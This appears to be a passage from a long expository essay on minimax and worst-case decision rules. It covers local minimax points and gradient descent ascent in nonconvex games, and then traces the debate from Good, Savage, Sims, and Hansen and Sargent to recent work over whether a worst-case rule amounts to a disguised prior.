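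Jin and colleagues instead define a *local minimax point*. The opponent's choice must be a local best reply. The learner's choice must be a local minimum of the loss when the opponent can adjust its reply within a small neighborhood. For example, take the loss

$$f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2,$$

which the learner minimizes over $x$ and the opponent maximizes over $y$. If the opponent stayed at $y=0$, the learner's loss would be $-x^2$, and $x=0$ would be the worst choice nearby. But when the learner moves to $x$, the opponent can reply with $y=5x/2$, which makes the loss $21x^2/4$. The point $(0,0)$ is therefore a local minimax point, even though $x=0$ is a bad reply to $y=0$. The opponent's choice at such a point cannot stand in for a least favorable distribution, because the learner's choice need not be optimal against it. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets the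 learner as solving a robust problem over an infinitesimally small set.

Training often uses *gradient descent ascent*, which lowers the loss in the learner's variable $x$ while raising it in the opponent's variable $y$. Jin and colleagues prove that as the opponent's steps become much larger than the learner's, the stable resting points become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. The method may cycle without reaching any resting point.

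A global minimax solution need not be a stationary point. Suppose the loss is $0.2xy-\cos y$, where the learner chooses $x$ between −1 and 1 and the opponent chooses $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. The robust choice is $x=0$, and the opponent's best replies to it are $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$. The learner would want to lower $x$ against the first and raise it against the second. If the opponent picks each reply with probability 1/2, the expected loss is 1 for every $x$, so the learner has no reason to move. This random choice is the opponent's least favorable distribution, and a training method that follows only one reply at a time cannot represent it.

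Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general. Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis showed in 2020 that even local solutions can be hard to find. They studied problems with linear constraints on the players' joint choices and looked for points where neither player can gain much from a small move. Such points exist when the tolerance is large enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Any method that uses only losses and gradients may need a number of evaluations exponential in the dimension, the required precision, or the steepness or smoothness of the loss.

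The problem is easier when the learner can always find the worst case, as with a short list of groups. Jin and colleagues prove that, if the loss is smooth, gradient descent against the worst case then approaches a stationary point of the worst-case loss. In the example with two curves, a learner who takes small enough steps to reduce whichever loss is currently higher gets close to $\theta=1/2$. The earlier method failed because it let the model converge between changes to the weights.

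### Randomizing over models or optimizing over functions

The examples suggest two ways to restore the correspondence. One is to randomize over models, which works whatever the shape of the loss in the parameters but assumes that only expected loss matters and that Nature cannot react to the draw. How often the developer draws a model also matters. If a hospital tosses a coin once to choose between models A and B and uses the chosen model for years, one group of patients has a loss of 1. A new toss for each patient gives both groups an average loss of 0.5, but two identical patients may get different answers.

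Optimizing over functions, as in MixMax, keeps the output deterministic, but it requires a loss that is convex in the prediction and a large enough set of functions that includes averages of its members. Suppose the two groups have the same inputs, but the correct prediction is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. A could be the model that always predicts 0, and B the model that always predicts 1. A function that always predicts 1/2 has a squared error of 0.25 in each group, half that of the coin toss. C was the robust choice only because the learner's set did not include this function.

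The error rate is not convex in this way, because the labels "cat" and "dog" have no average. A developer could train with a convex loss instead. Meunier and colleagues prove that the gap then disappears without randomization if the set of parameters is also convex. However, they cite earlier proofs that no convex loss can reliably replace the error rate under attack.

Including averages also takes more computation. No single network of the same size may be able to produce the average of two networks' outputs, so the developer may have to run both networks for every prediction. With a lottery, the developer has to run only the network that is drawn.

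## Whether a worst-case choice is a disguised choice of prior, 1950 to 2026

Since the 1950s, some statisticians and economists have held that a person who adopts a minimax rule should either defend the least favorable prior or give up the rule. Others regard that prior as a by-product of the calculation.

### Good's test and Savage's axioms

In 1952, I. J. Good stated the Bayesian position that a minimax solution is reasonable if and only if the least favorable prior is reasonable given one's beliefs. The statistician therefore has to judge the prior that the minimax calculation produces. *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2016) uses Good's remark as an epigraph.

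Good's test is a little too strict. The minimax rule for comparing two success rates would fail it, although that rule is also Bayes against independent priors that many statisticians would accept. A fairer test would require only that at least one prior supporting the rule be believable.

Leonard Savage's axioms, published in 1954, give a reason to think there must be a prior to judge. Anyone who obeys them behaves as if she were maximizing expected utility under one personal probability distribution, as *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) explains. If the commuter accepts the axioms, her choices reveal the probability she assigns to rain, even if she has never thought about it. She can then ask whether her minimax rule agrees with that probability.

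Savage knew that people often can't state their probabilities. In a 1957 letter to the philosopher Karl Popper, he wrote that he would gladly adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision, but added, "I despair of finding one".

### Choices that fit no single prior

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg challenged Savage's axioms with choices between bets on two urns. The first urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. To fit both choices, a single prior would have to give red and black each a probability below 1/2 in the second urn. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so no such prior exists.

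In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms that permit this behavior. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, a journal article of 2023, set out what they changed. The usual independence axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of the two is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third option has the same known odds in every state. They added that if two options are equally good, a lottery between them with known odds must be at least as good as either. Anyone who obeys these axioms has a set $\Pi$ of priors and ranks each option $f$ by its lowest expected utility:

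$$V(f)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb E_\pi[u(f)].$$

This is the Gamma-minimax criterion with utility in place of loss.

Suppose $\Pi$ contains every chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6 in the second urn, and a winning bet pays 1. A bet on either color is then worth 0.4 with the second urn and 0.5 with the first. Picking the color by a fair coin toss raises the value of a bet on the second urn to 0.5, because the chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the urn contains.

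An observer who saw only the bet on red could explain it with a prior of 0.4 for red, but explaining the bet on black requires a prior of 0.6 for red. A worst-case chooser can therefore look Bayesian in each problem while appearing to use a different prior each time.

### Sims's Dutch book and the reply

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the economist Christopher Sims criticized economists who recommended worst-case rules to central banks. He objected that such rules violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which holds that if two plans have the same result whenever some event fails to occur, that shared result should not affect which plan is better. He added that someone who applies the worst-case criterion "de novo" to each new set of choices can accept a *Dutch book*, a series of bets that together are certain to lose money.

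Suppose the commuter thinks that the chance of rain could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. A bookie deals with her in three steps:

1. He offers her two tickets for 0.99. One pays 1 if it rains and the other pays 1 if it stays dry. Together they always pay 1, so she buys them.
2. He offers 0.41 for the rain ticket. Judged alone, it is worth 0.40 in the worst case, so she sells.
3. He offers 0.41 for the dry ticket. In the worst case it is also worth 0.40, so she sells again.

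She has paid 0.99 and received 0.82, so she loses 0.17 whatever the weather. A prior below 0.41 would justify the first sale and a prior above 0.59 would justify the second, but no single prior would justify both.

The reply is that her mistake in the second step was to ignore the other ticket. With both tickets she is sure of 1. If she sells the rain ticket, she has 0.41 in cash and a dry ticket worth 0.40 in the worst case, or 0.81 in total, so she should refuse. In general, if she accepts a trade only when it does not lower the worst-case value of everything she holds, that value starts at zero and never falls. A certain loss would make it negative, so no series of such trades can produce a Dutch book.

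This reply addresses the bookie's argument but not the sure-thing principle, and it assumes that her set of priors stays the same between trades. If she updates every prior in the set on new data, the worst-case value of her holdings can fall without any trade, as in the earlier conflict between planning and re-solving. She must also keep track of all her bets, because their combined worst-case value can differ from the sum of their separate worst-case values. An ordinary Bayesian whose utility is linear in money can judge each ticket alone, because expected values add up.

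### A prior to inspect or a device to use

Sims accepted minimax calculations as a shortcut for people who have no time to work out their beliefs, but he thought that a central bank should accept fewer shortcuts than someone buying a washing machine. People who follow a reasonable-looking procedure may never notice that it implies beliefs they would firmly reject if they saw them written down. A least favorable prior makes those beliefs explicit. Sims treated it, like Jeffreys' prior, as a prompt for the imagination, to be compared with more direct assessments of beliefs and discarded if it makes no sense.

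The most practical form of the case for "yes" is that someone who would be embarrassed by the least favorable prior should reconsider the rule, even if nobody actually believes that prior.

The other side replies that the prior depends on things that have nothing to do with the facts. The least favorable prior for a coin's bias narrows as the planned number of tosses grows, and the least favorable die changes with the loss. The commuter's prior is also unstable. Suppose rain also spoils her picnic, adding 2 to her loss whether or not she takes an umbrella. The least favorable chance of rain is still 1/4 if she minimaxes regret, because no action could have saved the picnic, but it rises to 1 if she minimaxes loss.

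New options can change the least favorable prior too. Suppose she can also take a boat trip that gains 4 on a dry day and loses 10 in the rain. Under minimax regret, the least favorable chance of rain rises from 1/4 to 1/3, even though being able to take the trip is no evidence about the weather.

In the textbook chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent contrast Good's reading with their own. They treat the worst-case prior as a device for implementing a robust rule. It is worth inspecting, but they do not intend it as anyone's confident belief, because it depends on the utility function and the constraints of the problem.

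One of their examples shows how hard it is to infer a belief from a rule. Someone has to decide which of two models generated the data and earns a reward for a correct answer. One rule correctly identifies the first model 90% of the time. If both rewards are equal, the rule is optimal for a person who gives the first model a prior probability of 0.68. If the reward for identifying the second model is half as large, the same rule is optimal for a person whose prior probability is 0.51. Only the product of the prior probability and the reward affects the decision, so a rule that favors the first model could reflect either a belief that the model is more likely or a judgment that identifying it correctly matters more.

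Sims therefore agrees with Hansen and Sargent that a decision maker should look at the prior. But Sims treats an odd prior as a reason to discard the result, whereas Hansen and Sargent never expected the prior to match the decision maker's beliefs.

### Choosing a prior by minimax

*Bayesimax Theory* (2025) proposes choosing a prior by finding a problem in which a minimax player has to state one explicitly, and it recommends that prior for general use.

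The problem is a game of "prior disclosure" in which a statistician sees the data and announces a prior. The resulting posterior is then scored by a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian's only optimal move is to announce her own prior, whatever the data. The paper therefore calls the prior that a minimax player announces the implicit prior of minimax reasoning. It argues that this prior is suitable for someone with no prior information, because minimax reasoning ignores such information.

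Under a logarithmic score, the prior maximizes the uncertainty about the parameter $\Theta$ that remains, on average, after the data $X$ arrive:

$$H(\Theta\mid X)=H(\Theta)-I(\Theta;X).$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the prior, and the second is the information that the data provide. Here the task is to predict the parameter, so less informative data increase the expected loss, which the least favorable prior maximizes. When the task was to predict data under log loss, the least favorable prior maximized $I(\Theta;X)$ instead.

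The two priors can be nearly opposite. For 100 tosses of a coin, the Bayesimax prior among Beta distributions is Beta(5.53, 5.53), which favors nearly fair coins, while Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), favors heavily biased ones. In large samples, the Bayesimax prior concentrates where the Fisher information is lowest, which is where Jeffreys' prior puts the least weight.

The statistician can apply the chosen prior to every decision about the coin, which an ordinary least favorable prior does not allow. But the prior still isn't a stable belief, because it depends on the planned number of tosses. By the paper's formula, which is fitted to its numerical results, a statistician who planned for 200 tosses would start from about Beta(7.59, 7.59). The paper acknowledges this dependence and notes that the prior can also change with the scoring rule, and with whether the statistician describes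 the coin by its chance of heads or, say, its log-odds. Someone who wanted to use minimax reasoning to choose a prior would first have to decide on the number of tosses, the scoring rule and how to describe the coin.

### Updating the least favorable prior

A decision maker can also check the prior against data. In July 2026, Lim and Park asked whether someone who adopted a minimax rule would still want to follow it after seeing the results.

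A Bayesian updates a prior when data arrive, but a minimax statistician has no obvious prior to update. If she starts with every possible prior and updates each one, she ends up with every possible prior again and so learns nothing, as long as every state gives the observed data a positive probability.

Lim and Park fill the gap with the least favorable prior $\pi^*$, because the minimax action remains optimal after $\pi^*$ is updated on the data. Otherwise the statistician could lower her average loss under $\pi^*$ by switching to a better action for some datasets, but the minimax rule already minimizes that loss. The updated prior therefore gives a reason for the minimax action, and Lim and Park propose asking whether a sensible person could accept that reason.

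#### Stoye's example

Their main example comes from the econometrician Jörg Stoye. In a trial, a fair coin decides whether each patient gets a treatment, and each patient's outcome is either a success or a failure. A planner uses the results to decide whether future patients should get the treatment. Her regret is the success rate she gives up by choosing the worse option.

Stoye showed in 2009 that the minimax-regret rule gives the treatment one point for each treated patient who succeeds and each untreated patient who fails. The planner adopts the treatment if it scores more than half the possible points, and tosses a coin if it scores exactly half.

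Suppose 99 of 100 treated patients succeed, and 550 of 1,000 untreated patients do.

| | Patients | Success rate | Points for the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 100 | 99% | 99 |
| Untreated | 1,000 | 55% | 450 |
| Total | 1,100 | | 549 |

The treatment needs more than 550 points, so the rule withholds it, even though the estimated benefit is 44 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.

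To see what the rule protects against, let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the true success rates with and without treatment. Before the coin toss, a patient's chance of scoring a point is

$$\tfrac12\mu_1+\tfrac12(1-\mu_0)=\tfrac12\big(1+\mu_1-\mu_0\big).$$

The rule's expected regret therefore depends only on the size of the effect, $d=|\mu_1-\mu_0|$, and equals $d$ times the chance of a wrong choice. This product is small when $d$ is tiny, because a mistake does little harm, and when $d$ is large, because a mistake is very unlikely. For 1,100 patients it is largest at $d\approx0.023$.

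A least favorable prior can put probability only on states where the rule's regret is largest. Lim and Park conclude that *every* such prior puts all its probability on an effect of 2.3 percentage points in one direction or the other. Updating cannot change this, because an effect with zero prior probability still has zero probability after any data. Stoye had made a similar point about one particular prior.

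That prior gives equal odds to success rates of about 51% with treatment and 49% without, and to the reverse. After 549 points for the treatment and 551 against, the chance that the treatment is better falls to about 48%. To justify withholding it, the planner would have to attribute 99 successes in 100 patients to luck.

The data in this example are extremely unusual. A fair coin would assign about 550 of the 1,100 patients to treatment, and 100 is 27 standard deviations below that. The rule's guarantee averages over all possible assignments, so the rule's behavior after such an unlikely split barely affects the guarantee. The guarantee is strong, since the largest expected regret is only about half a percentage point. When the two groups are equal in size, the rule picks the option with the higher success rate.

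#### Less extreme cases

Lim and Park also found disagreements in a real experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues had told about half of them how many other men supported women working outside the home. The information raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23.5% to 32.0%.

Lim and Park divided the men into subgroups by up to three characteristics at a time. In 18 subgroups, the minimax-regret rule would withhold the information even though a one-sided test favored providing it at the 10% level. Two of these results also passed at the 5% level. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. The rule counts 7 points for the informed men who signed up and 15 for the uninformed men who didn't, for a total of 22 out of 46, just short of half. The subgroups overlap, and some of so many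 tests would pass by chance. But the examples show that the rule can reject the better-performing option even when the imbalance in group sizes is ordinary. It can also make the opposite mistake and recommend a treatment whose estimated effect is negative.

In another example, two studies estimate the effect of a policy, each with a standard error of 1. The true effect in the first study may differ from the effect in the target population by up to 2, and the true effect in the second by up to 1. The minimax-regret rule uses only the second study. If the estimates are 5 and −0.05, it rejects the policy because the second estimate is negative, although the first suggests a benefit even after allowing for the possible difference and sampling error.

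Every least favorable prior in this problem makes the target effect about 1.13 or −1.13. Lim and Park point out that the first study's estimate of 5 is nearly two standard errors above the largest first-study effect such a prior could allow. The gap is in fact larger, because for the first study to be worthless, its true effect must have the same distribution whether the policy helps or harms. That keeps the effect between −0.87 and 0.87, so the estimate is more than four standard errors above that range.

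#### A criterion that survives the data

Lim and Park's remedy is a criterion under which the plan and the later choice always agree. The decision maker specifies a distribution $\mu$ over the data she might see, and for each dataset $z$ a set $Q_z$ of beliefs that she expects to consider once she has seen it. She then chooses the rule that solves

$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mu}\Big[\min_{\pi\in Q_z}\mathbb E_\pi\big[u(\delta(z),\theta)\big]\Big].$$

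Nature picks its worst case separately for each dataset, so the decision maker can choose her action separately for each dataset too. If she is free to choose any rule, $\mu$ does not affect what she does after seeing the data. The set $Q_z$ could contain every belief that confines the effect to a confidence interval, so it need not come from updating a prior. With this set, the regret version of the criterion leads her to adopt the treatment in Stoye's problem whenever its estimated effect is positive.

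This removes the conflict between planning and acting but loses the original guarantee, because the new rule may not minimize the largest regret over all states. It also answers only part of Sims's objection, since someone who used the criterion but judged the bookie's two tickets separately would still lose 0.17.

### What a worst-case model commits its developer to

In machine learning, it helps to separate the three readings of "disguised prior" that the umbrella problem introduced.

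The first, *representation*, can fail for a single network with a nonconvex loss, because the robust model may not minimize the average loss under any mixture of the groups. In that case, the developer has not chosen a prior even in this weak sense.

*Belief* is a poor description even when a supporting mixture exists. In the earlier example with two groups and one prediction, the second group supplied 10% of the data and received a weight of 0.75. A developer who trains this way need not expect three quarters of future users to come from that group. The weight could instead express importance, as in Hansen and Sargent's model-selection example. A developer who expects the second group to remain at 10% gets the same model by counting each of its errors 27 times as heavily as an error in the first group, but she still has to defend that ratio.

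*Commitment* depends on how the model is used next. The earlier label has probability 0.9 in one group and 0.2 in another, so the minimax forecast under log loss is 0.5. If 90% of users come from the first group, the label's frequency is 0.83. A hospital that treats patients only when the forecast exceeds 0.6 would treat nobody, although the frequency is well above that threshold. The developer used the least favorable mixture to limit the worst log loss, but the hospital is applying it to a treatment decision, for which it was not least favorable.

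DoReMi makes this kind of transfer by design, reusing a small model's data mixture to train a much larger one. The mixture then serves as an input to a new problem, as an ordinary prior would.

### Whether the ambiguity set is itself a prior

Someone who denies having chosen a prior must still choose an ambiguity set, the set of distributions to guard against. This choice is a judgment about the world, and it is more drastic than most priors in that a distribution outside the set has no influence on the rule, however bad the consequences would be if it were true.

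The judgment is also cruder than a prior, because the set cannot express degrees of plausibility. When the commuter thought that the chance of rain was between 0.4 and 0.7, the least favorable chance was 0.4. She may have found 0.4 far-fetched and 0.6 likely, but the criterion treated them alike. If she lowered the limit from 0.4 to 0.2, the least favorable chance would become 1/4, and under the minimax rule she would sometimes leave the umbrella at home. Her behavior can depend entirely on where she draws the boundary, which may be the part of the judgment she is least sure of.

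Unlike the least favorable prior, the set can stay the same when the loss or the available actions change, so it has the best claim to be called a prior opinion in a worst-case analysis. Given the set, the loss and the available actions determine which member the rule is optimal against.

In their 2001 paper, Hansen and Sargent start from one approximate model and penalize alternatives by their relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. The strength of the penalty depends on how confident the decision maker is in her model, given the historical data. To set it, they ask how easily one could distinguish the alternatives from the original model using the available data.

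The same idea works for the dispatcher with three recorded calls, who used a ball with a radius of 0.146 nats. If calls really followed a distribution at the edge of that ball, three calls would on average favor that distribution over the original by odds of only about 1.5 to 1. After 100 calls, the odds would be about 2 million to 1. The radius is therefore defensible with three observations but far too large with 100.

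Detection provides little guidance on the set's shape. In their 2016 paper, Hansen and Sargent alter the measure of divergence so that the set includes particular alternatives, such as a different rate at which economic growth returns to normal, but the decision maker has to name those alternatives herself.

Sims also complained that economists had focused on the wrong uncertainties. The papers he criticized guarded against small errors in the coefficients of a model of the economy, but they took for granted the long-run relation between inflation and output and ignored the fact that interest rates cannot fall far below zero. Sims thought that uncertainty about such matters was much more important. A rule that is robust within a narrow, convenient set stays close to the rule that is optimal under the original model, and calling it "robust" can discourage people from examining what the set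 leaves out. Group DRO carries the same risk when its list of groups is incomplete.
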